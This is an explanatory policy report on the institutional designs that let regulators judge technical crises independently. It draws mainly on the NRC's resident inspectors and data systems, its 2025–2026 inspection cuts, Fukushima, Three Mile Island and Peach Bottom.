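# Institutional designs that give regulators independent technical judgment in crises

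## What does a regulator need in order to judge a crisis for itself?

Governments supervise dangerous technologies such as nuclear power stations, airliners and chemical plants through specialised agencies, or regulators, which license firms, inspect them and in many cases can order them to stop. In 2026 the US government made its first attempts to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. A regulator can normally spend months on a question and ask the firm for more documents, but in a crisis it may have only hours, and the firm that built or runs the technology usually knows much more about it than the officials who have to decide.

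An earthquake struck Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and the tsunami that followed knocked out the power supply at Fukushima Dai-ichi, a nuclear station belonging to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The working reactors had shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling, and the government had to decide that evening whether to declare an emergency and whom to evacuate. At around 17:00, Prime Minister Naoto Kan called in Nobuaki Terasaka, head of Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and asked him where the plant's emergency diesel generators were, but Terasaka could not say. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, the official investigators' account, reports that he had only fragments of information about the plant's condition and no firm understanding of its design.

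Kan then asked TEPCO to send people who could explain. The four who came told him in general terms that if things got worse, the water in the reactors would fall and the fuel would be damaged, and that the batteries behind the backup cooling systems would last about eight hours. They had no detailed picture of the plant either. A firm's account can be unreliable because the firm slants it, which is the usual worry, or because the firm's own people do not know what is happening. An authority with no second source cannot tell which is the case.

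An authority makes an independent technical judgment when it reaches a conclusion about a hazard from evidence and analysis it can check without trusting the firm concerned. The authority can still use the firm's information if it has a way to detect errors. For example, it can check a pressure reading from the firm's own gauge against another instrument or calculate what the gauge should show.

### Legal independence is a separate matter

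A regulator can be free of political control and still know only what the firm it regulates tells it. Conversely, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, is part of a cabinet department but employs its own engineers and test pilots. Public argument about regulators mostly concerns their legal position: who appoints and dismisses an agency's heads, who sets its budget, and which ministry, if any, oversees it.

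The nuclear engineer Gail Marcus discussed regulatory independence in *Japanese Regulation* (2011), a post on the blog Nuke Power Talk five months after the Fukushima accident. She distinguished between a regulator's organisational independence, which depends on where it sits in government, its independence from the licensee (the firm that holds the operating licence), and its staff's ability to assess the technical situation for themselves. She wrote that the Japanese debate had dwelt mainly on organisational independence. NISA, the regulator, was weak in that respect because it belonged to the economy ministry, which also had to consider power supplies. But Marcus was at least as troubled by *amakudari*, the system under which government personnel departments arranged for officials to move into companies that their own agency regulated. She did not object to people moving between regulator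 and industry on their own initiative, and thought some of this movement healthy.

Her remaining point was about training. Most Japanese officials were generalists who rotated between posts, even in highly technical areas, so agencies relied on committees of outside experts and could not recognise an expert's mistake. Moving NISA out of the ministry would have relieved one pressure on Terasaka, but he still would not have known where the generators were.

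In the United States, regulators' legal independence has recently weakened. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling covers only that commission, but members of dozens of similar bodies now probably serve at the president's pleasure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, among the agencies affected. Even before the ruling, the leading point of a roundtable summarised in Bowen and Ponangi's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) was that a year of developments had challenged the NRC's independence. The change can be overstated, because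 the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government but worked under layers of independence and oversight, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*.

The two kinds of independence are distinct, but each can affect the other. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, who do the technical work. Conversely, a commissioner whose decision is backed by a published analysis is probably harder to overrule quietly than one who has only a firm's assurance.

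### Six requirements

To reach its own conclusion in a crisis and act on it, a regulator needs raw data, staff who can interpret the data, its own tests or models, legal power to act, protection from those a halt would harm, and speed. A halt is any order that takes a technology out of use, whether it shuts a reactor, grounds a fleet of aircraft, or suspends the training or use of an AI model.

Raw data are readings that reach the regulator before the firm has selected or summarised them. *Emergency Response Data System* (Alemu, 2022) describes how the NRC's operations centre receives such data directly from the plants' computers in real time. The firm still has some control over the feed, because the instruments belong to the plant and its operator switches the link on when it declares an alert or a more serious emergency, as the NRC explained when it made the system compulsory.

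The regulator then needs staff who can interpret those readings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, wrote in its 2018 guidance *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* that a regulator's independence in making decisions "depends greatly on the competence of its staff", who should be able to assess outside advice as well as whatever the firm submits. A regulator can hire outside experts, but it remains responsible for its decisions. It can also easily lose this competence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which advocates new nuclear energy and so has no obvious interest in a stricter NRC, warns that experienced leaders are leaving the NRC and that too little of their knowledge is being passed on to newer staff.

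With its own tests or models, an authority can predict what will happen next, which no gauge can show. World Nuclear News' *Fault lines in Japanese nuclear regime* recounts that Japan's government had set up a system called SPEEDI to forecast where radiation would spread in an emergency like Fukushima. But the earthquake and tsunami cut the power to many monitoring posts and washed others away, and this type of forecast also requires data on how much the plant is releasing. An authority's model can therefore depend on the firm's data even if nobody planned it that way.

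Legal power is a separate requirement, because an authority may understand a hazard well but be unable to stop it. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged two federal regulators to act on remote isolation equipment, which lets workers shut off a leak from a distance. More than two years later, its recommendations were still open, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

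A halt costs money, and whoever bears the cost, which may be the firm, its customers or a ministry that wants the electricity, will press against it. The IAEA's advice is largely financial. It recommends stable funding that does not depend on fines, and a budget that needs no approval from the parts of government that promote the technology. But regulators can also lose their independence in other ways. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Japan's parliamentary inquiry described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO before the accident as capture, a regulator's drift towards the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees.

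In a crisis, a regulator also needs to reach its judgments quickly. According to the timeline in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, TEPCO told NISA at around 16:45 that two reactors might have lost their emergency cooling. NISA verified this itself and had the economy minister's consent to an emergency declaration by about 17:35. Prime Minister Kan then asked about the risk of an explosion or a meltdown, officials could not answer many of his questions, and he left for a meeting of party leaders. The declaration came at 19:03. When the prime minister's office later began sending advice to the plant, the superintendent had usually already decided what to do. On the few occasions when he and the office disagreed, he and TEPCO gave way, although the people in the office knew less about the plant than he did.

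Some of these requirements conflict. Congress could try to restore some of a commission's independence by requiring a supermajority of commissioners for any decision, so that the president's party would need a vote from the minority. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules might leave an agency much less able to act quickly, or to act at all.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator in a crisis can make the mistake of letting a dangerous system run or of halting a safe one. People remember the missed dangers, but a needless halt can cut off electricity or strand passengers, and it makes the next order harder to defend. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to the 2018 guidance that states must control radiation risks "without unduly limiting the contribution of nuclear energy" to development. Officials who worry most about needless halts tend to wait for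 proof, and the FAA was among the last regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash in 2019.

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous system keeps running, and *C* the loss from halting a safe one. Halting is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*). If *L* is nine times *C*, the authority should halt the system once *p* passes 10%.

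The hard part is estimating *p*. Suppose that an authority faces 100 alarms, that five of them are real, and that the firm plays down every one. If the authority always believes the firm, it misses five dangers, at a cost of 45*C*. If it never believes the firm, it orders 95 needless halts, at a cost of 95*C*. If it has its own test, which catches four of the five dangers and wrongly flags ten of the safe systems, it misses one danger and orders ten needless halts, at a total cost of 19*C*. Without the test, the authority can only be more or less suspicious of the firm, which trades one kind of error for the other. If it ordered fourteen halts at random, as many as with the test, it would on average catch fewer than one of the five dangers.

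This argument has a limit. If missing a real danger does 99 times as much harm as halting needlessly, the threshold falls to 1%, and halting at every alarm does less harm (95) than relying on the imperfect test (109). Where the possible harm is large enough, a government can reasonably stop a technology on thin evidence. But it will need evidence to decide when to lift the halt, or it will have to take the firm's word that the fault is gone.

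### Five institutions

Five institutions, four of them American, show different ways of meeting these requirements.

| Institution | What it oversees | Can it order a halt? | Main source of independent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | US nuclear power plants | The inspectors cannot; the NRC can | Staff who work full time at the plant |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority (Japan) | Japanese nuclear plants | Yes | Its own specialists and safety research |
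| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | US transport accidents | No | Wreckage, recorders and its own laboratories |
| Chemical Safety Board | US industrial chemical accidents | No | Evidence from the accident site |
| FAA | US civil aviation | Yes | Its own engineers, test pilots and flight data |

The two boards that cannot order a halt, the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board, investigate accidents. The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to establish the facts and probable cause of an accident, and the board then issues recommendations. It sits outside the Department of Transportation and has "no power to write a rule or issue a fine", according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. That separation leaves it free to criticise the FAA, but it usually gets evidence only after people have died, and some evidence never reaches it. Most cockpit voice recorders used to keep only the last two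 hours of sound, a limit that the FAA raised to 25 hours on the board's advice, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The Chemical Safety Board is in a more precarious position, since President Trump had moved to eliminate it before a chemical tank failed in Longview, Washington, in May 2026 (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*).

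The FAA's entry also needs a qualification, because the agency lets manufacturers' employees carry out many of its checks. The NRC instead stations its own employees inside the plants, where they can watch reactors during normal operation.

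## What do resident inspectors let the US nuclear regulator see for itself?

Until the late 1970s, the US nuclear regulator knew its plants mainly from visits. Inspectors from five regional offices made about two trips a month to each operating reactor, staying two to five days to read a sample of the firm's records and watch a few activities. They spent about a quarter of their time inspecting, according to Greher, Thompson and Slider's *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (1980). A resident inspector works for the regulator full time at one firm's site. The early residents spent at least half of their time inspecting, and they could watch tests that a visitor would only have read about.

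### From a pilot to every plant

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, tried resident inspection at two locations between mid-1974 and late 1976 by basing an inspector near a cluster of reactors. The inspectors spent more time on site and knew the plants better, and an evaluation found no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity.

NRC staff compared four designs: an extension of the existing approach, at least one full-time inspector at every site, round-the-clock inspection, and round-the-clock inspection with someone always watching the control room. They chose full-time inspectors at every site, which would more than double on-site hours for 30% more money. The round-the-clock designs cost far more, and the staff thought they would add little benefit. They also judged that the chosen design carried the greatest risk to objectivity, since a lone inspector would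 deal with the same people every day. They hoped to reduce that risk by picking experienced inspectors, keeping them in touch with their supervisors and limiting their years at one site.

In April 1977 President Carter asked the NRC to put resident inspectors at power reactors, and the commissioners approved the programme that June. Twenty inspectors started work at plants in 1978, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC. On 30 September 1979 the NRC had 40 inspectors on site, short of its goal of 49, partly because of administrative trouble and partly because the accident at Three Mile Island that March had drawn staff away.

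The accident also made the programme bigger. In July 1979 the commissioners decided on at least two residents at most sites. Greher and colleagues thought that having a colleague on site was the best protection against an inspector growing too close to the firm. The NRC hired so fast that it used up its pool of experienced inspectors, and managers worried that the regional offices would suffer for a time. Staffing reached 94% of the target by December 1980, according to the NRC's *Task I.B.2*, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident. Plant owners welcomed the inspectors but would not say that the inspectors made the plants safer.

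For some years the NRC made poor use of what its inspectors saw. In *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985), Congress's audit office, the GAO, urged it to plan inspections using its own database, firms' reports of events and estimates of risk. The NRC began compiling quarterly inspection data in October 1985.

### What an inspector does

Resident inspectors watch operators run the plant from the control room, read their log, and examine equipment on foot during tours called walkdowns. Much of a reactor's safety equipment sits idle until an emergency, so a closed valve or wrongly set switch can disable it without anyone noticing. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told its inspectors to check for themselves that such systems were set up correctly, look inside panels for unauthorised jumpers (temporary wires that bypass a circuit), and compare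 what they found with the firm's records.

Plants regularly test their standby equipment, and a resident inspector watches some of the tests. The firm's paperwork records that a pump passed, but the inspector can also find out whether the gauge was calibrated, whether the crew followed the procedure and whether anyone put the pump back into service afterwards.

The resident inspector reads the firm's corrective action log, where staff record defects and what they did about them. After walking through the building, the inspector can tell whether an entry matches the pump it describes. Plant workers can bring safety concerns to the inspector without going through their managers, and the inspector can approach them too. According to the NRC, the resident gives the agency its initial evaluation when something goes wrong. Residents mostly work office hours, with some inspections at night and on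 weekends.

The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) provides the best evidence that daily presence finds more than visits. It reviews ten years of findings about how firms handle their own defects. Inspectors made 972 such findings, more than under any other procedure, and twelve were rated above the lowest grade of seriousness. Residents and regional inspectors found all twelve in their ordinary work, and none came from the team that visited every second year to examine the defect log in depth. Twelve is a small number, and the team may have had benefits not reflected in a count of findings, such as a view of the whole site.

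Even two resident inspectors see only a sample of what happens at a site. Until 2025 the basic inspection programme came to about 2,000 hours a year for a site with two reactors, including the hours of visiting specialists. Inspectors also can't see some faults on a tour. If an engineer miscalculated years ago how much cooling a pump must deliver, the pump will look fine and may pass its tests, and another engineer will need the original calculations to find the mistake.

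### Living near the plant without joining it

The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, with at least two at each plant and a few at fuel factories and construction sites. Some came from the Navy's nuclear programme or the industry, and others straight from college. Recruits train at the agency's technical centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and at plants alongside experienced inspectors. They then face an examining board of at least three people, and every three years they take a refresher course on their type of reactor.

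Resident inspectors usually live in the towns around their plants. The NRC discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors. The NRC requires its employees to discuss with a supervisor anything that might look like a conflict of interest.

It is now unclear whether the NRC limits how many years a resident inspector can spend at one plant. The NRC (2013) gave a seven-year limit in its inspection manual, and the agency's public account gave the same figure in 2022. The March 2025 edition of that manual chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, no longer contains the seven-year rule. It keeps an older sentence that places no limit on residents' total time in the job as long as their performance is acceptable. The rule may still appear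 in another document.

The 2025 edition keeps other safeguards. Residents must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Supervisors talk to them several times a week and assess their objectivity in annual reviews. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the firm, and its managers ask plant executives for their views on the inspectors. That gives inspectors some reason to worry if they are unfair to a firm, and perhaps also if they are merely persistent.

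### The specialists, the data and the models

Residents are generalists, and Congress doubted from the beginning that one person could know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, so the NRC kept its specialists. Experts in fire protection, radiation, security and other fields, most of them from the regional offices, make 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. But in a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, only 52% of residents said they got timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions, as Lochbaum reported.

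In an emergency the NRC works from an operations centre at its headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. During the Three Mile Island accident, headquarters staff relied on the telephone for plant data. Reading out numbers took too long, callers made many errors, and experts wasted time on apparent problems that were caused by wrong figures. The NRC therefore built the Emergency Response Data System, a live data feed from the plants. In trials at three plants, response teams made quicker assessments and were better at predicting what would happen next, according to the NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989). They also stopped asking plant staff for numbers and instead asked what they planned to do.

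Today each reactor's computer sends the NRC a new set of readings every 15 seconds. They cover the condition of the core and its cooling system, the containment building around the reactor, radiation levels, and the wind at the site, which determines where a release would go. The plant's computer tags each reading as sound or suspect. The NRC tests the link with every plant each quarter.

The feed has gaps that limit the regulator's independent view. According to Alemu, only the firm can switch the feed on, and it has up to an hour to do so after declaring an alert, the second-lowest of four emergency levels. When the NRC introduced the system, it did not ask for readings from before the connection, so headquarters could still learn about the early part of an accident by telephone. The NRC also required no new instruments, so if a gauge fails, headquarters sees the same wrong number as the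 control room. A resident inspector who can get to the control room covers some of these gaps and can see what the operators are doing, which the feed does not show.

The NRC uses its own models to turn readings into forecasts. It keeps a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) computer model of each operating plant, which covers the ways equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the reactor core. Analysts can mark a pump as broken in the model and see how much the estimated chance of core damage rises. Another program, RASCAL, estimates how much radioactive material an accident might release, where the wind would carry it and what doses people would receive.

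The NRC's risk models and dose program both still depend on the plant owners. The NRC compares its risk models with the owners' own, and the dose program needs information about the state of the reactor. In March 2011 the NRC had few readings from Fukushima, so it ran the program with assumed damage. Based on the results, it advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave. Japan's evacuation zone was much smaller, largely because the two governments made different assumptions about the reactors.

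### From a finding to a shutdown order

A US reactor's licence lists the safety equipment that must be working and how long the plant may run without it, often days or hours. Suppose a resident inspector finds a backup pump that would not have started. The inspector tells the plant, which must fix it. If the inspector can show that the pump is inoperable, the firm has to repair it within the licence's time limit or shut the reactor down, and no one at the NRC needs to sign an order. Much of a resident's power therefore lies in arguing with the firm's engineers about whether equipment really works.

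The NRC then rates the finding by colour. For most reactor safety findings, the rating depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, White up to one in 100,000, Yellow up to one in 10,000, and Red anything above that. Suppose the model puts the chance of core damage at 1 in 100,000 a year with the pump and 3 in 100,000 without it, and the pump was out of service for three months. The increase is 2 in 100,000 for a quarter of a year, or 5 in a million, which is White. If the pump had been out all year, the finding would be Yellow. A firm that disputes the rating can present its own analysis before the NRC decides the colour, so it matters that the NRC has its own model.

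The NRC enters the ratings in a table called the action matrix, along with performance figures that the plants report every three months. The matrix sorts reactors into five categories, and the NRC inspects those in lower categories more. Reactors in the lowest category must shut down. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in the top category and five in the second, according to NucNet. The commissioners loosened the matrix in January 2026, directing in *Staff Requirements* (2026) that White findings the firm discovers itself should no longer count in it. Inspectors will still follow up on those findings.

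The matrix works over months, so for urgent problems the NRC usually begins with a confirmatory action letter, which records what the firm has agreed to do. The letter lacks the legal force of an order, but it can keep a plant shut. In 2012, after a steam generator tube leaked at the San Onofre plant in California, the owner agreed in such a letter not to restart until the NRC was satisfied, and the plant never ran again.

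If the firm will not agree, the NRC can issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes its licence. The commissioners can issue these orders themselves and have delegated the power to senior staff, but not to resident inspectors. The main officials who hold it are the executive director for operations, who heads the staff, and the director of the headquarters office in charge of reactors. An order can take effect at once if public health or safety requires it. The firm can then demand a hearing and ask for the order to be suspended in the meantime, on the ground that it rests on suspicion or error and lacks adequate evidence. Officials who expect that challenge need evidence to show a judge, and they can use the resident's notes, the specialists' calculations and the risk model. The near-miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio later tested how much evidence they would require.

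### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law, required the NRC to look for efficiencies in its inspections. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to revise its oversight of reactors "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks", as the NRC quotes it. From July 2025 inspectors aimed for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the average. In February 2026 the NRC staff proposed much larger cuts.

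| Type of inspection | Hours per site each year, before | Hours per site each year, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Defect logs, performance figures and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total falls by 38%. The staff kept two residents at every existing plant and cut only 232 hours a year from the residents' own procedures, so most of the reduction falls on visiting specialists. Inspectors will also work remotely where documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

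In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Douglas Weaver argues for cutting inspection hours because reactors have become safer while the hours have barely changed. Events that could have led towards core damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency reactor shutdowns run at about half their early rate. He gives part of the credit to equipment that plants added after Fukushima. The figures are good evidence that the plants improved but weaker evidence that they need less inspection, because inspection hours stayed nearly the same throughout and the trends don't show how much of the improvement the inspections caused.

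Matthew Marzano, another commissioner, voted for most of the package but raised a different objection in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026). Most findings from engineering inspections are of very low safety significance (Green), he wrote, because inspectors are looking for equipment that is close to failing but has not failed yet. If the NRC judges these inspections by how serious their findings are, they will look like a waste of time until an accident requires the equipment to work. He wanted a team of engineers at each plant every year.

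He lost that vote. The staff had proposed cutting engineering inspections from 280 hours a year to 175. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 25 March, the commissioners approved the 175-hour inspection only once every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, nearly 80% below the old level. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* presents the difference as time freed for more important oversight. If the NRC does not use it that way, the yearly total will fall to roughly 1,130 hours, plus the time needed for the team inspection of defect logs, which the staff had wanted to abolish and the commissioners kept in a smaller form every third year. Engineering teams are the most likely to find an old design error, and the staff's list of drawbacks includes the risk of missing such hidden faults.

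The commissioners also raised the threshold for documenting a finding. Inspectors could previously document a problem that might have become serious. Now the problem generally must have had some actual effect, such as a reactor trip or a safety system that could not do its job. If a pump has lost some of its spare capacity but would still work, the problem is minor. The firm must still correct it, but the public inspection reports will contain fewer findings. The 2025 manual also tells managers to stop inspectors from charting minor issues, so it is harder for the NRC to notice a slow decline made up of many small faults. At least one senior official seems to have objected. The approval sheet for the proposal shows that the Midwest regional office did not concur. The NRC has not published the written dissent, which concerned the new threshold.

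Residents will fill some of the gap left by the specialists. The staff expect them to spend 40 to 80 hours on the engineering inspection in years when there is one, and about 60 more hours a year on emergency planning, security, operator training and spent fuel. They will also act as a reserve for other inspections. Marzano worried about overloading them, and the commissioners ordered extra training. Seven resident offices had already fallen below 90% of their staffing in 2025, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). The NRC also missed its targets that year for completing basic inspections and for sending residents to other sites, which Aird attributed to the autumn government shutdown.

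Security inspection changed in the same direction. On 3 April 2026 the commissioners approved a security inspection programme that uses about half the previous resources, according to the NRC. By 2028 the agency will stop leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. Plant operators will run the drills themselves while the NRC observes, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported.

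The agency is reorganising too. A new Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector will oversee the regional inspectors, enforcement, investigations and workers' allegations, according to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*. One director could handle a problem from inspection to penalty, but enforcement loses its separate office. In *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, Camacho (March 2026) reported plans to abolish the office that coordinates security and emergency response, which also published the guide to the live data feed. The commissioners described the agency's resources as shifting "from oversight to licensing" and asked for regional inspectors to learn licensing work.

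The staff will review the new programme by December 2028, and the commissioners kept the option of restoring inspections if they see a significant decline in safety. But the staff's own proposal listed drawbacks, including that fewer inspections could delay the discovery of early signs of such a decline.

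## When has the US nuclear regulator failed to form or act on its own judgment?

The NRC has had the power to shut down reactors since it began work in 1975, so its worst failures have had other causes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the officials who advised an evacuation lacked reliable data. At Peach Bottom in 1987, the NRC had resident inspectors but did not know what the operators were doing at night. At Davis-Besse in 2001, NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then let the plant keep running.

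### Three Mile Island: a reading from the wrong place

The accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on one of the station's two reactors stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam while the instruments indicated that the valve had closed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no gauge showed whether water covered the fuel. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

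The NRC missed a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1977 a similar sequence of events began at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, but an operator stopped the leak by closing a second valve. According to *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), an NRC-sponsored history, neither Babcock and Wilcox nor the NRC effectively warned other plants.

By Friday 30 March, radioactive gas was building up in one of the plant's buildings, and at 7:10 a.m. the operators opened a vent to relieve the pressure. At about 8:00, a reading taken from a helicopter 130 feet above the exhaust stack was 1,200 millirems an hour. People in the area normally receive 100 to 125 millirems a year. But the gas thinned out quickly, and the reading at the edge of the site was 14 millirems an hour.

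NRC headquarters staff in Bethesda, Maryland, had heard, wrongly, that the plant was planning a long, continuous release. Lake Barrett, a section leader, quickly estimated that this would cause radiation of 1,200 millirems an hour on the ground at the north gate. Almost as he announced the figure, someone called from Harrisburg to ask about a reading of 1,200 millirems. The officials assumed that the reading had been taken outside the site, and they did not check with the NRC's own people at the plant.

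At about 9:15 Harold Collins, an emergency planning official, telephoned Pennsylvania's emergency agency and recommended evacuating people up to ten miles downwind. Collins knew the reading came from above the stack, but he thought the state of the plant justified the advice anyway. The state's radiation experts, whose measurements showed nothing significant off the site, were furious. Governor Richard Thornburgh would not move people on the word of an official he had never heard of, so he called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie. Hendrie had just told his colleagues that he and the governor were like "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". He told Thornburgh that people downwind should stay indoors, in effect overruling his own staff.

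Around midday, with more releases possible, the two men agreed that pregnant women and young children should leave, and Thornburgh applied the advice to a five-mile radius. Many others left too. Walker estimates that about 144,000 people fled from within fifteen miles at some point in the crisis, half of them on that Friday.

The people giving the advice that morning lacked the raw data, although both the state and the NRC's staff at the plant had the correct figures. They were also misled by two matching numbers that seemed to confirm each other but represented different things. One was calculated from a false report, and the other was measured in the plume itself. Harold Denton, the senior NRC official who had backed the evacuation, flew to the plant that afternoon and concluded that the reactor was a much less immediate threat than he had believed in Bethesda.

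### The hydrogen bubble

The NRC's second mistake that weekend came from its own analysis. The damaged fuel had produced about 1,000 cubic feet of hydrogen, which collected in the dome of the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. The bubble was already a problem because it would expand if the operators lowered the pressure to bring in more cooling water, and might then uncover the fuel. On Friday evening Hendrie began to worry that it could also burn or explode.

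Hydrogen needs oxygen to burn, and there was almost none in the vessel at first. But radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen (radiolysis). Hendrie did a rough calculation, disliked the answer, and asked Roger Mattson, a division director, to look into it. Mattson's staff consulted laboratories and companies around the country. Robert Ritzman, a chemist, gave the most influential early estimate. He said the oxygen might grow by as much as 1% of the bubble's volume a day, but he thought 0.1% was more likely and said it could be zero.

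By Sunday morning the upper limit had become the working figure. Mattson and three colleagues agreed that the bubble was already 5% oxygen, enough to burn, and was gaining one percentage point a day. At that rate it would reach the 11% or 12% needed to explode in about a week. Mattson did not think the danger was immediate, since nothing in the vessel seemed likely to ignite the gas. But another official then told the commissioners that it might ignite by itself if the temperature rose. The four commissioners who were in Bethesda agreed informally that everyone within two miles of the plant should be advised to leave.

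The error was in the chemistry. Radiolysis produces oxygen, but that oxygen also recombines with hydrogen to make water, so it builds up in the bubble only if it forms faster than it recombines. More hydrogen in the water speeds up recombination, and the vessel held so much hydrogen that oxygen disappeared as fast as it formed. Reactors of this type normally run with some hydrogen in their cooling water, which has the same effect. The headquarters staff knew about recombination but could not work out its rate. They mostly asked the outside experts how fast oxygen would form and how violent a burn would be, and seldom asked whether any oxygen would be left over.

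Victor Stello, a senior NRC engineer at the plant, had a colleague, Mat Taylor, work through Saturday night on whether oxygen would build up in the hydrogen bubble. Taylor found Oak Ridge National Laboratory experiments from about ten years earlier which implied that it would not. On Sunday afternoon, General Electric and a laboratory run by Westinghouse agreed. An employee of Babcock and Wilcox had already given the NRC correct information, but the agency disregarded it. At about 4:20 p.m., a commissioner telephoned Hendrie, who was by then at the plant, to tell him that the commissioners planned to advise an evacuation. Hendrie explained that the bubble could not burn, and they dropped the idea.

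On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported, citing an unnamed NRC source, that the hydrogen bubble in the reactor might reach a critical point within two days, and about 42,000 people left their homes that night and on Sunday. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report of the commission that President Carter appointed, called the fear groundless and noted that the NRC made no effort to tell the public it had been wrong.

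The missing requirement here was staff who could interpret the data. The NRC had no specialist in the chemistry of reactor water, and one of its officials told the commissioners on Sunday that "this agency needs chemists". The episode also shows that a regulator's own analysis is not always better than the firm's. The NRC reached its wrong conclusion without relying on the plant's owner, while a manufacturer with an obvious interest in reassuring people was right. Stello saved the NRC from its error because he could check the reasoning and had enough standing to argue with Mattson, which he did at Harrisburg airport minutes before President Carter landed there.

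### Peach Bottom: nobody watching at night

Eight years later Stello was the NRC's executive director for operations and had the power to close a plant. He used it on Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania station, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received an allegation that operators were sleeping in the control room. From the next day the NRC kept inspectors there almost continuously, two at a time on the evening and night shifts. On 31 March it ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 had already stopped for refuelling.

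According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Managers had either known and condoned it or should have known. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, added that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended and some had played video games on duty.

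The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The reasons included the operators' conduct and the failure of plant and corporate managers to find and correct it. The order did not depend on any broken equipment. Time's *Wake Me If It's a Meltdown* called the shutdown the first such action. The NRC gathered its own evidence in the week between the allegation and the order.

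Yet the sleeping had gone on for five months at a plant with resident inspectors, and the NRC learned of it from a tip. The agency again lacked raw data, but this time nobody there had the information. The residents worked mainly by day, the sleeping happened mainly at night, and a dozing operator leaves nothing in the plant's log. A firm also will not report such a problem if its managers tolerate it.

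The NRC depends heavily on firms to report their own problems. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by POGO, a watchdog group that thinks the NRC is far too close to the industry, quotes a GAO finding that plant owners were the first to identify all 16 significant events the NRC reported for 1993. This is not damning in itself, since a plant has hundreds of workers and only a couple of resident inspectors, and the owners did report the events. But it means the NRC's knowledge of a plant depends on the owner's willingness to look for problems.

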